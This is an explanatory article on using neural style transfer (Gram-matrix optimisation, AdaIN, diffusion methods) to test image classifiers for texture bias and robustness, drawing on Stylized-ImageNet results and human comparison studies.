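# Neural style transfer as a robustness test for image classifiers

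## What is a style-transfer test, and why use one?

Neural style transfer redraws one picture in the colours, brushwork or surface pattern of another while keeping the objects of the first picture in place. Researchers use it to test image classifiers, programs that assign a photograph to one of a fixed list of categories. They take a labelled photograph, replace its surface pattern, and check whether the classifier still gives the original label.

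Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) give an example in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They tested ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, on three pictures. It classified an ordinary photograph of a cat as "tabby cat" with 71.1% confidence, and a close-up of elephant skin as "Indian elephant" with 81.4%, followed by "indri" (a lemur) and "black swan". For the third picture, they used style transfer to apply the texture of the elephant skin to the cat photograph. People still recognise a cat in the result, but ResNet-50 returned the same top three classes, in the same order, as for the skin alone: "Indian elephant" (63.9%), "indri" (26.4%) and "black swan" (9.6%). That left about 0.1% for all the other classes, including every breed of cat.

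A single picture chosen to illustrate a point cannot establish how often this happens or why, but it gives us reason to suspect that the classifier never relied much on the cat's shape.

### Classifiers and their scores

An image classifier takes a grid of pixel values and returns a number for each possible class, scaled to add up to 100%. These numbers are the confidences quoted above. A high confidence doesn't guarantee a correct answer, as the elephant-skinned cat shows. Training adjusts the classifier's internal weights over many labelled photographs until its outputs match the labels.

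Most work on style-transfer tests uses ImageNet, a collection of photographs from Flickr and other search engines, with labels checked by paid online workers. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the version that became standard, which has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images, each with exactly one label. Some classes differ only slightly, such as the 120 breeds of dog. A photograph labelled only "strawberry" may also contain an apple, in which case a classifier that answers "apple" has not really made a mistake. The organisers therefore allowed five guesses. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images for which the correct label is among the five highest-scoring classes, while top-1 accuracy counts only the highest. Geirhos and colleagues report 76.1% top-1 and 92.9% top-5 accuracy for ResNet-50,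 so a top-5 figure from an older paper is not comparable with a top-1 figure from a newer one.

ImageNet is still the most common benchmark for networks of this kind, according to *ViT-5* (2026), which describes a classifier that reaches 86.0% top-1 accuracy after training on ImageNet alone. Training on much larger collections raises accuracy further. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports 89.3%, with only a final linear layer fitted to the ImageNet labels.

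Two kinds of network matter here: convolutional neural networks (CNNs) and vision transformers. A CNN, such as ResNet-50, slides small filters across the picture. Each filter responds to one local pattern and produces a map of where that pattern occurs, called a feature channel. Later layers apply more filters to these maps, so their responses depend on increasingly large regions of the picture. A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and processes them much as a language model processes the words of a sentence. A 224-by-224-pixel picture gives 196 such patches. In every layer, each patch can draw information from any other, however distant.

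Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, point out that a CNN has the importance of neighbouring pixels built into every layer, whereas a transformer has to learn nearly all spatial relations from data. Their transformers scored a few percentage points below comparable CNNs when trained on ImageNet alone, but matched or beat them when trained on 14 million to 300 million images. That handicap has since disappeared, as the best earlier CNN result that *ViT-5* lists for comparison is 85.5%. However, the early evidence on texture is about CNNs and may not apply unchanged to transformers.

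### Distribution shift

ImageNet's validation images come from the same sources, through the same procedure, as its training images. Testing on them is a sensible way to check that a classifier has not merely memorised its training set, but it can miss a classifier's reliance on a misleading pattern that both sets share. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) demonstrate this with a toy problem in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures of the same kind, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes were moved to other positions, because it had learned location.

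At least three rules solve the original problem: go by shape, go by location, or count white pixels (the moons are smaller). All three give the same answers on pictures from the same source, so telling them apart requires a test set on which their answers differ. The shortcuts a network can use also depend on its design, and a CNN could not have used location in this case. The same paper describes a real-world example, in which a network for detecting pneumonia in X-ray scans did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan, and to combine this with how common pneumonia was there.

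A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later applied to. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes natural shifts from synthetic ones. A shift is natural if the test images are unmodified, for example new photographs of the same classes, or objects photographed in a wider variety of scenes. It is synthetic if someone has altered existing images to test robustness. Style transfer is a synthetic shift, as are noise, blur, simulated fog and adversarial examples (images with small changes computed to cause an error). Synthetic shifts are practical because researchers can define them exactly and apply them to any image, whereas the shifts that occur when a classifier is in use have no such definition.

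### Texture and shape

The everyday meanings of "texture" and "shape" are too loose for an experiment. In their 2018 paper, Geirhos and colleagues define texture as an image region whose statistics are "spatially stationary", meaning that the mix of local patterns is roughly the same throughout the region. Elephant skin and a picture crammed with bottles both qualify, but a single bottle does not. The paper defines shape as the set of contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, including contours inside its silhouette.

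In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead base their definitions on human perception. They define a texture as a pattern that repeats consistently within patches of various sizes, as in a honeycomb, and a shape as a geometric structure that does not repeat. They also distinguish global shape, the overall structure of the object, from local shape, its distinctive smaller parts. For example, an iPod and a comic book have nearly the same global shape, a rectangle, but different local shapes.

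The two sets of definitions agree on clear cases. At small scales, they don't clearly separate texture from shape, because textures are made of small edges and contours. Replacing texture therefore almost inevitably disturbs some local shape, and scrambling global shape leaves much of the local shape intact. This affects how to interpret several of the findings below.

### Why texture might be enough

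By early 2019, several results had cast doubt on the usual account of how CNNs recognise objects, at least for ImageNet. In that account, early layers respond to edges, middle layers to parts such as wheels and car windows, and the last layers to whole cars, while texture plays a minor part.

The oldest of them is from Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*. They ran the ImageNet training photographs through VGG-19, a CNN already trained to recognise objects. They kept only the Gram matrix from its final pooling layer, a table of how strongly pairs of feature channels are active together across the picture. The table does not record where in the picture each feature occurred. They then trained a simple linear classifier to name the object from the table alone. It reached 87.7% top-5 accuracy, against 88.6% for the complete network.

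This striking result shows only that the network can do without the positions of its features at the last step. It leaves open whether a texture such as fur or bark would be enough on its own, because the network had learned its feature channels from whole, labelled photographs. At the depth used, a channel responds to a large region and may well encode a substantial part of an object. Gatys and colleagues thought the result was to be expected, since the task is to name an object regardless of where it appears.

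In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) removed much of this ambiguity by making each feature depend on only one small patch of the picture. Their networks, called BagNets, are variants of ResNet-50 in which many filters cover a single position instead of a three-by-three neighbourhood. A BagNet computes the evidence for every class in every patch, averages it over all patches, and picks the class with the highest average, so the arrangement of the patches does not affect the answer. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, about 2% of the area of the picture, BagNets reached 87.6% top-5 accuracy. With patches of 17 by 17 pixels they reached 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet, the CNN that won the ImageNet competition in 2012.

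So most of ImageNet can be solved without global shape, but the local evidence that remains includes more than texture. Brendel and Bethge looked up which patches carried the most evidence. Flamingos were recognisable by their beaks and book jackets by their lettering. For the tench, a large fish, the patches with the most evidence showed fingers against a greenish background, because people tend to photograph the fish while holding it up. Beaks and fingers are local shapes under either definition given above, so BagNets show that local evidence is enough without showing that texture alone is.

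Local patterns could be enough to classify an image without being what an ordinary network uses. Brendel and Bethge tested this by scrambling photographs with the texture-synthesis method of Gatys and colleagues, which preserves local patterns but destroys their global arrangement. People find many of these pictures very hard to recognise, but the accuracy of VGG-16, a close relative of VGG-19, fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. The comparison somewhat favours the network, because the method reproduces the statistics of a CNN's features. The method is also known not to work for ResNet and DenseNet architectures, and in other experiments in the same paper, the deeper, more accurate networks combined information across larger distances than VGG-16 did. The evidence for reliance on local patterns is therefore fairly strong for VGG-16 but weaker for its successors.

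Independent support came from psychologists who did not use style transfer. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, filled object silhouettes with the surface texture of other objects. Shape appeared to play some role in how a trained CNN classified artefacts, and little or none for animals. Networks also failed on glass figurines and outlines, but classified some plain silhouettes correctly. The researchers hypothesised that such networks have access to some local shape features but not to global shape.

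An ordinary accuracy score doesn't reveal any of this. In ordinary photographs elephant skin appears on elephants, so a classifier that relies on skin texture and one that relies on shape will agree nearly every time. A test has to separate the two clues. Geirhos and colleagues tried using silhouettes and line drawings, but a CNN trained on photographs may fail on a drawing simply because drawings are so unlike its training data. Style transfer offered a way around this problem, since a restyled picture keeps the colour and surface detail of a natural image while its texture no longer fits the object. Kim and colleagues describe the choice as a practical workaround, which seems fair.

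### Three designs and one question

Researchers build style-transfer tests in three ways:

- They restyle every image in a test set with unrelated art. For Stylized-ImageNet, Geirhos and colleagues gave each ImageNet photograph the style of a painting drawn at random from a collection of 79,434, using a fast method called AdaIN.
- They join the shape of one class to the texture of another, as with the elephant-skinned cat, and record which of the two the classifier names. These are cue-conflict images.
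- They search for the style change that makes one particular classifier err, as Xu, Tao and colleagues (2020) did in *Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack*.

The resulting scores measure different things. Random restyling measures accuracy when texture is no longer informative. Cue-conflict images measure whether a classifier relies more on shape or texture, but a classifier that relies heavily on shape can still be poor at recognising it. The search comes closest to measuring worst-case performance. Random restyling and cue conflict are both still in use. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), for example, applies both in studying whether language helps in training image classifiers.

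Few people need a classifier that recognises cats with elephant skin, so the value of these tests depends on what else their results predict. *Stylized Meta-Album* (Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues, 2025) argues that some real shifts resemble a change of style. Aerial photographs of the same region vary with the sensor, season and time of day, and medical images vary with how the sample was stained and prepared. Mussard and colleagues concede that natural variation would be preferable for testing, but its sources are often unknown or beyond the researcher's control. Style transfer let them combine 20 styles with 20 classes in each of 12 datasets and vary the proportions as they chose.

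This argument assumes that classifiers that cope better with artificial changes of style also cope better with real ones in unaltered photographs, and there is reason to doubt this. Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions, including a stylised copy of the ImageNet test set. They found that robustness to synthetic shifts at most weakly predicted robustness to the natural shifts they had available. This finding covers many kinds of synthetic shift, and style transfer could be a better or worse predictor than the others. Kim and colleagues note that recent studies also reach conflicting conclusions on whether shape or texture drives ordinary accuracy.

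## How does neural style transfer make a test image?

Style transfer combines a content image, which supplies the objects, with a style image, which supplies the new look. In their 2018 paper, Geirhos and colleagues used a slow method for the cue-conflict images and a fast one for Stylized-ImageNet. Both methods represent style as a set of statistics of the feature channels in VGG-19, the object-recognition network from the texture experiments above. Newer methods based on diffusion models work differently.

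### Optimising the pixels

The slow method first appeared in a preprint, *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (2015). The standard account is by Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2016), in *Image Style Transfer Using Convolutional Neural Networks*. The method involves no training. VGG-19 stays fixed, and only the pixels of the new picture change:

1. Run the content image through VGG-19 and store the responses of every channel in one fairly deep layer, conv4_2.
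2. Run the style image through the same network and store the Gram matrices of five layers, from the shallowest (conv1_1) to a deep one (conv5_1).
3. Start with a picture of random noise, run it through the network, and measure how far its responses and Gram matrices are from the stored ones.
4. Calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect that distance, adjust all the pixels to reduce it, and go back to step 3.

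The distance, or total loss, is a weighted sum of a content loss and a style loss. The content loss is half the sum of the squared differences between the chosen layer's responses to the new picture and to the content image, over all channels and positions. Because it compares responses position by position, a cat's ear in the wrong place raises the loss. The style loss adds up the squared differences between the entries of the new picture's Gram matrices and those of the style image, scaled for each layer's size, and weights the five layers equally.

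The ratio of the weights sets the strength of the effect. Gatys and colleagues mostly gave the content loss about a thousandth of the weight of the style loss. At one ten-thousandth, the image was a textured version of the painting with hardly any of the photograph left. At one tenth, the photograph was easy to recognise but the painting's style was less evident.

The choice of content layer also affects how much of the photograph's fine detail remains. A shallow layer (conv2_2) kept much of it, so the painting's texture looked blended over the photograph. With conv4_2, the photograph's edges and colours changed to fit the painting, while the objects stayed in place. A robustness test needs the conv4_2 result, because a classifier could still use any original texture that remains.

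### Why a Gram matrix keeps texture and loses layout

A Gram matrix has one row and one column for each feature channel in a layer. The entry for channels i and j is

G(i, j) = Σₖ F(i, k) × F(j, k)

where F(i, k) is the response of channel i at position k, and the sum runs over all positions. The entry is large if both channels respond strongly in the same places.

For example, a tiny layer might have two channels and three positions, with responses [1, 0, 2] in channel A and [0, 1, 1] in channel B. Multiplying the responses at each position and adding the products gives 1 + 0 + 4 = 5 for A with itself, 0 + 0 + 2 = 2 for A with B, and 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 for B with itself, so the Gram matrix is [[5, 2], [2, 2]]. Swapping the first and third positions in both channels changes A to [2, 0, 1] and B to [1, 1, 0], but the matrix stays the same because the sums contain the same products in a different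 order. The same is true of any other shuffle that moves both channels together. If only A is swapped, the entry for A and B falls from 2 to 1 because the two channels' responses now coincide less.

The matrix therefore doesn't record where a feature occurs. Suppose one channel responds to dark creases and another to grey surfaces. Elephant skin then produces a large entry for that pair, whether it is on the left or right of the picture. Leaving out position fits the statistical definition of texture given earlier. Researchers still use the procedure to study texture, for example in *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026).

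Some local layout survives, however, because each response depends on a whole patch of the picture. VGG-19 uses three-by-three filters and halves the resolution at each pooling step, so a response in conv1_1 depends on 3 × 3 pixels and a response in conv5_1 on 156 × 156, which is about 70% of the width of a 224-pixel-wide picture. As a result, when Gatys and colleagues applied texture synthesis to an ordinary photograph in their 2015 paper, adding deeper layers enlarged the regions that kept their local arrangement.

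A Gram matrix can therefore carry parts of objects from the style image into the new picture. Kim and colleagues show cue-conflict images where this happened. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) makes the same criticism and adds that the texture cue also carries colour.

Another, smaller exception appeared in one of the 2015 examples. A yellow box near the bottom left of the source picture reappeared in about the same place in the synthesised texture, although the Gram matrix should contain no information about its position. Gatys and colleagues traced this to channels that respond only along the picture's borders, probably because the network pads each picture with zeros.

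The same paper shows that the statistics depend on what the network has learned, since texture synthesis failed when the weights were random instead of trained. "Texture" in these methods therefore means texture as measured by one object-recognition network, and another network might separate texture from layout somewhat differently.

### AdaIN: one pass instead of hundreds

The full set of Gram matrices in the 2015 texture model contained about 852,000 numbers. Gatys and colleagues noticed that matching only the average response of each channel in five layers, 1,024 numbers in all, was enough to produce interesting textures. *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization* (Huang and Belongie, 2017) introduced a fast method that uses a similarly short description, the mean and standard deviation of each channel.

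Their system has three parts. The encoder consists of the first layers of VGG-19, unchanged, and turns both pictures into feature channels. The AdaIN step then adjusts each channel of the content image to have the mean and spread of the same channel in the style image:

AdaIN(x, y) = σ(y) × (x − μ(x)) / σ(x) + μ(y)

Here x is a content channel and y is the matching style channel. For each channel, μ is the mean over all positions and σ is the spread. A second network, trained in advance as a decoder, then turns the adjusted channels back into a picture.

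A channel with the content values 1, 3, 5 and 7 has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2.24. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If the style channel has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, multiplying these values by 1 and adding 10 gives the second row of this table.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Mean | Spread |
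|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content image (α = 0) | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 2.24 |
| Full strength (α = 1) | 8.66 | 9.55 | 10.45 | 11.34 | 10 | 1 |
| Half strength (α = 0.5) | 4.83 | 6.28 | 7.72 | 9.17 | 7 | 1.62 |

Position 4 still has the highest value and position 1 the lowest. The layout is preserved because the content image still determines where the channel's responses are stronger or weaker, while the style image sets their overall strength and variation.

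The strength α controls how far the feature values move. The decoder receives (1 − α) times the original content features plus α times the adjusted ones, so at α = 0.5 each value moves halfway. A tester can change α for each picture without retraining.

Matching each channel's mean and spread, as AdaIN does, also matches the diagonal of the Gram matrix in that layer. Each diagonal entry is a channel multiplied by itself and summed over positions, which equals the number of positions times the sum of the channel's squared mean and squared spread. Channel A above has three positions, mean 1 and squared spread 2/3, so the first entry of the matrix is 3 × (1 + 2/3) = 5. AdaIN does not match the other entries, which describe pairs of channels. Shifting and stretching a channel doesn't change its correlations with other channels, so the adjusted features keep the photograph's correlations. Huang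 and Belongie suggest that also transferring such higher-order statistics might improve the results.

Huang and Belongie trained the decoder on roughly 80,000 photographs and a similar number of paintings. The content loss is the distance between the features of the decoded picture and the adjusted features that the decoder received. The style loss compares the means and standard deviations of the decoded picture's features with those of the style image in four layers of VGG-19. When they instead gave the decoder the features of both pictures side by side, without AdaIN, the outlines of objects in the style image were clearly visible in the output. Reducing the style image to two numbers per channel, as AdaIN does, seems to keep most of its objects out.

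### What the tester chooses

Researchers often choose a method by how fast it runs. Gatys and colleagues reported in 2016 that their optimisation method could take up to an hour for a picture of about 512 by 512 pixels. Hardware has improved since, but optimisation is still much slower than AdaIN. On a recent laptop graphics processor, Mussard and colleagues needed over a minute per image with optimisation and 0.020 seconds with AdaIN. At those speeds, restyling ImageNet's 50,000 validation images takes at least 35 days with optimisation and about 17 minutes with AdaIN. Restyling the 1.28 million training images takes more than two years with optimisation and about seven hours with AdaIN.

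Mussard and colleagues thought the slow method made better pictures but chose AdaIN anyway. The slow method is practical for a small test set, so Geirhos and colleagues used it for their 1,280 cue-conflict images and used AdaIN for Stylized-ImageNet. By using different methods, they also wanted to prevent networks trained on Stylized-ImageNet from doing well on the cue-conflict images merely by adapting to one method's artefacts.

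The next choice is the strength of the stylization, α, which Geirhos and colleagues set to 1 throughout Stylized-ImageNet. A lower value keeps more of the photograph, including its original texture, so a classifier that relies on texture may still label the image correctly. A high score at low strength is therefore weak evidence that a classifier can do without texture.

The same value of α can also produce very different amounts of change, because the change depends on how far the statistics of the two pictures differ. If the style channel in the table had mean 4 and spread 2.24, the values would not change at all, even at full strength. *What Can Style Transfer and Paintings Do For Model Robustness?* (Lin, van Zuijlen and colleagues, 2020) makes this point about AdaIN in general. For training images, it found that restyling photographs with other photographs worked about as well as using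 paintings, provided the collection was large. The benefit was usually smaller when both photographs showed the same class, presumably because their statistics were more alike. Test images would also change less if the style images resembled the content images.

The source of the styles also determines what a wrong answer means. Paintings vary widely, and their textures are mostly unrelated to the classes in the test. Close-ups of skin or fur suggest a competing class, which a cue-conflict test needs. Ordinary photographs have a more natural range of colours and surfaces, but they may add parts of recognisable objects.

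All these sources normally change colour along with texture, so a classifier that fails may have been relying on colour. Huang and Belongie describe separating the two by adjusting the style image to the colours of the content image before the transfer. Comparing results with and without this adjustment would indicate roughly how much of an accuracy loss is due to colour.

The tester can give each picture one style or several. Each photograph in Stylized-ImageNet appears in only one style, so if a classifier gets a restyled picture wrong, the tester can't tell whether it would have got it right with another painting. Mussard and colleagues restyled each photograph once from each of 20 style classes, such as clouds or a school of painting. This shows which styles cause errors on the same photograph, but it takes 20 times as much computation and storage. The 20 versions of a photograph are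 not independent test cases, and Mussard and colleagues kept them all on the same side of the split between training and test data.

### Restyling with diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. To generate a new picture, it starts from noise and removes a little at each step, often following a text description. Recent style-transfer methods build on such models, and *StyleID++* (2026) distinguishes two families that need no additional training. The first supplies the style as an extra condition or changes the starting noise and the denoising steps. The second modifies the model's self-attention, through which each position in a picture draws information from other positions.

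Self-attention computes three lists of numbers for each position: a query, a key and a value. It compares each position's query with the keys of all positions, then averages their values, giving more weight to the positions whose keys match best. *AttenST* (2025) adapts this to style transfer by keeping the content image's queries, which encode its layout and meaning, and replacing its keys and values with ones derived from the style image. Each position in the content image then takes its appearance from the parts of the style image that match it best. The denoising also starts from an encoded version of the content image instead of fresh noise, which helps preserve the image's structure.

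AdaIN and the Gram matrix apply one summary of the whole style image everywhere. Attention matches each position separately, so sky can take its appearance from sky and skin from skin. However, the model learned to match positions within a single picture, and style transfer requires matches between two pictures with unrelated layouts. On its own, attention also matches each position independently of the others, so *StyleID++* uses similarities within the content image to make the matches more coherent. Copying from particular places in the style image may also carry over recognisable pieces of it.

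Another approach uses a written instruction instead of a style image. The survey *Instruction-based Image Editing* (2026) covers models that follow requests such as "turn this into a painting". To keep the objects in place, one system it describes guides the diffusion model with an edge map extracted from the original. Edge maps preserve contours explicitly, which neither AdaIN nor the Gram matrix does. However, the tester specifies the style only in words and cannot say which statistics of the picture will change.

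*CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed robustness test of this kind. It covers eight changes of style (cartoon, plush toy, pencil sketch, painting, sculpture, graffiti, video game and tattoo) and six kinds of weather. The diffusion model Stable Diffusion 2.0 generates each picture from scratch, without a content image or a style image. Dünkel and colleagues trained a small set of extra weights, known as a LoRA adapter, for every combination of class and change. The adapter captures the difference between, for example, a description of a cat and a description of a cat in painting style. Multiplying the adapter by a larger number strengthens the effect, much like raising α. The adapter is inactive for the first quarter of the denoising steps, which largely determine the layout, so it mainly changes the appearance of a picture that the model would have generated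 anyway.

This design lets researchers compare models at several strengths, and the ranking can change with strength. In painting style, a standard vision transformer lost less accuracy than the other models at low strength but more at high strength. Dünkel and colleagues varied strength with their own method, so this result may not carry over to AdaIN, but it is a good reason to report results for more than one value of α.

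### Why keeping the label is an assumption

A restyled image keeps the label of the original photograph. If restyling makes the object unrecognisable, that label is wrong in practice, but the test still counts the classifier's answer as an error when it differs from the label.

Neither method ensures that the object stays recognisable. The optimisation method's losses compare channel responses and Gram matrices in VGG-19, and neither loss includes the object's class or a human viewer's judgement. AdaIN minimises its losses only while training the decoder, not for each test image. Gatys and colleagues point out that usually no image matches both the content and the style perfectly, so the result is a compromise and may lose the details that identified the object.

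How serious this is depends on the class. Many of ImageNet's dog breeds differ in their coats, so a restyled picture may clearly show a dog without showing which breed. Style transfer has then removed evidence that a person would also need to identify the breed. For a similar reason, Mussard and colleagues left out images that people recognise mainly by colour.

The style can also add something that has its own label. Gatys and colleagues observe that no one can render a picture in the style of van Gogh's *The Starry Night* without structures that resemble stars. Dünkel and colleagues found that many classifiers failed abruptly at a certain strength of the cartoon style, and suggest that this may be because "comic book" is itself an ImageNet class. A classifier that labels a cartoon of a cat "comic book" has arguably not made a mistake.

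Instruction-following editors also sometimes replace the original picture instead of restyling it. *ImagenWorld* (2026) reports that some models returned an entirely new image in 17% of editing tasks, and that Flux.1 Kontext, a widely used editor, did so in 14.4%. These rates cover many kinds of edits, so the rate for restyling alone may differ. Even if the new picture shows the right class, comparing it with the original no longer isolates the effect of style.

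Checking every image by hand is slow, so researchers have looked for automatic checks. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) edits individual objects in test images, then verifies that little has changed outside the intended region. That check works for replacing seagulls with pigeons, but not for restyling, which is supposed to change the whole picture. *AIFR* (2026), a face recognition paper, deals with portraits that diffusion models have given makeup or an anime look. It cites a metric designed to assess whether the person's identity, which is the label in face recognition, survives a change of style.

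For object classes, an obvious check is whether another classifier still recognises the object. Mussard and colleagues chose their styles with a separate automated filter, then used this check to confirm the choice. On each of the chosen styles, a classifier retained on average more than 80% of its original accuracy. However, using such a check to discard images also removes those that people can recognise but classifiers cannot, which are the images a robustness test is meant to find.

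Dünkel and colleagues measured this side effect on images that people had labelled. A filter based on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, caught 90% of the images that had lost their class, but also rejected 36% of those that had not. They replaced it with a filter that applies four criteria and removes an image that fails at least two. Two criteria compare the image with a text description, and two compare it with its unaltered version. The new filter caught 88% of the images that had lost their class and rejected 12% of the others. They did not use filters trained on ImageNet, to avoid favouring the kind of model under test. In a user study, about 1% of the remaining images did not show their class. These results suggest that filtering can work well, but they cover one set of generated images, so a tester using AdaIN would have to check the filter again.

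### The unstyled reconstruction as a control

Even a recognisable restyled image differs from its photograph in more than style. At α = 0, AdaIN does not change the features, and the decoder simply reconstructs the content image. The reconstruction is inexact because the deeper layers of VGG-19 lose some pixel detail. The optimisation method adds a faint noise that, according to Gatys and colleagues, resembles the network's filters. Either the reconstruction error or the noise could lower a classifier's accuracy without any change of style.

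Testing the classifier on unstyled reconstructions as well separates the effect of the style change from that of the reconstruction. Setting α to 0 in AdaIN, or removing the style loss in the optimisation method, produces these reconstructions. If a classifier scores 76% on the original photographs, 70% on the reconstructions and 40% on the restyled images, reconstruction accounts for 6 points of the drop in accuracy and the change of style for the other 30.

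Tests that use diffusion models need the same control. Dünkel and colleagues found that ResNet-50 correctly classified 68% of the pictures that Stable Diffusion generated from a plain description of the class, with no change of style. The figure rose to 74% after they fitted the descriptions to ImageNet's photographs. They started from these better-matched pictures and counted only the additional errors that appeared as the shift grew stronger.

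When the model starts from a real photograph, the tester can encode and decode the picture without editing it. *PRISM* (2025) did this with medical images, and a classifier's outputs hardly changed, but small text in the images was reproduced poorly. That could matter for ImageNet, where the lettering on a book jacket is among the strongest local evidence for its class.

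## How well do classifiers and people recognise restyled images?

The best-known set of restyled test images is Stylized-ImageNet. Geirhos and colleagues made it by applying AdaIN once to each ImageNet photograph, at full strength and with a randomly chosen painting. They skipped paintings smaller than 224 by 224 pixels, and cropped the others to the largest possible square before shrinking them to that size. Paintings could be reused, and with 79,434 in the collection, each supplied the style for at least 16 training images on average. Because the paintings were chosen without regard to the image labels, the new texture is unrelated to the class.

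### The first results

Geirhos and colleagues tested ResNet-50 and three BagNets. BagNets add up evidence from small patches, ignoring how the patches are arranged. The table gives top-5 accuracy in percent for each combination of training and test images.

| Network | Trained and tested on ImageNet | Trained on ImageNet, tested on restyled images | Trained and tested on restyled images | Trained on restyled images, tested on ImageNet |
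|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9 | 16.4 | 79.0 | 82.6 |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 86.4 | 4.2 | 48.9 | 53.0 |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 80.3 | 2.5 | 29.3 | 32.6 |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 70.0 | 1.4 | 10.0 | 10.9 |

The top-5 accuracy of the ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs fell from 92.9% to 16.4%. Five random guesses among 1,000 classes would include the right one 0.5% of the time, so the network still recognised some images. Part of the drop may come from damage done by AdaIN's decoder rather than from the change of style.

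After training on restyled images, the same architecture, ResNet-50, reached 79.0% on them. Most restyled images must therefore still contain enough information to identify the objects, and the first network scored only 16.4% because it had not learned to use that information.

However, the 79.0% comes from a fairly easy test. The training and validation images were made with the same collection of paintings and the same AdaIN decoder, so the network was classifying new photographs in familiar styles. Part of its improvement may come from adapting to AdaIN's artefacts.

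The last column shows that the network trained on restyled images still did well on ordinary photographs, scoring 82.6%. Some of that accuracy could be left over from earlier training, because Geirhos and colleagues started from weights already trained on ImageNet, which gave better results than random weights, according to an appendix to the paper. The BagNets suggest that not much was left over. They also started from ImageNet weights, yet after training on restyled images, the one with 9-pixel patches fell from 70.0% to 10.9% on ordinary photographs.

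### What the patch-limited networks prove

The BagNet results are a check on how much of the original texture survives restyling. A BagNet with 9-pixel patches can use colour, surface pattern and tiny pieces of contour. It reached 70.0% accuracy on ordinary photographs but only 10.0% on restyled images, even after training on them. Restyling had removed most of the class information in such small patches.

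Networks that see larger patches lose less accuracy on restyled images. When trained and tested on restyled images, the 9-pixel BagNet reaches only 14% of the accuracy it has when trained and tested on ImageNet. The figure is 36% for the 17-pixel BagNet, 57% for the 33-pixel one and 85% for the full ResNet-50. This is good evidence that networks need information from larger regions to do well on Stylized-ImageNet.

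These results are weaker evidence that recognising restyled images requires global shape. The 33-pixel BagNet ignores how its patches are arranged, yet it scored 48.9%, nearly a hundred times the chance level. ResNet-50's 30-point lead over it must come from relations across more than 33 pixels, but these could be within a head or a wheel and need not involve the outline of the whole animal or car. The low scores for the smallest patches also can't be attributed to changes in texture alone. AdaIN also redraws fine contours, so a BagNet may fail on a restyled flamingo because the beak is smudged.

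### How people compare

In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested people on Stylized-ImageNet, which Geirhos and colleagues had not done in 2018. The test was part of a much larger comparison with 90 people, 85,120 trials and 17 sets of images. Twelve of the sets apply changes such as noise, blur, rotation or low contrast, most at several strengths. The other five contain sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, cue-conflict images and restyled images from Stylized-ImageNet. Five people each classified 800 restyled images.

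Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern to cut short further processing in the brain. This allows a fairer comparison with networks that process a picture in a single pass, but Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that people might do better with more time. Participants had practised on 320 undistorted images but none in the style of a painting.

Participants chose from 16 everyday categories, such as dog, chair and airplane, because few people can name a hundred breeds of dog. To get comparable answers from a classifier, the researchers averaged its probabilities over all the ImageNet classes in each category. Together, the categories cover 227 of the 1,000 classes. Using broad categories removes one of the label problems described earlier, because a restyled terrier only has to look like a dog. It also makes the test much easier, with a chance level of 6.25%,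 so the scores are not comparable with the 16.4% above.

The strongest of the 52 models tested were more accurate than people on 12 of the 17 test sets, including the restyled images. People did better on sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict images and strongly blurred images. Averaged over all 17 test sets, training set size had the largest effect on accuracy. A standard ResNet-50 scored 55.9%, and Noisy Student, a CNN trained with 300 million images, scored 82.9%.

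People kept their lead over classifiers on cue-conflict images but lost it on Stylized-ImageNet, although style transfer produced both sets. The backgrounds may explain this. The objects in the cue-conflict images came from pictures with a white background, which keeps their outlines fairly clear. Most ImageNet photographs have a natural background, and AdaIN gives the object and its surroundings the same texture. If people depend on outlines, Stylized-ImageNet should be harder for them. The two sets also differ in method and in the kind of style image, and these differences could explain the result instead.

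A newer analysis of the same human data puts the difficulty of restyled images on a common scale. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, argue that the strength settings of different distortions are not comparable, and that human accuracy is a better yardstick. They convert each accuracy a to its logit, ln(a / (1 − a)), which spreads out values near 100%. The difficulty score is then

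(mean logit on the altered images − mean logit on undistorted images) / standard deviation on undistorted images

On undistorted images, the mean logit was 2.14 (about 89% correct) and the standard deviation was 0.28. If people got 60% of a set of altered images right, the logit would be 0.41 and the score would be (0.41 − 2.14) / 0.28, or about −6.2.

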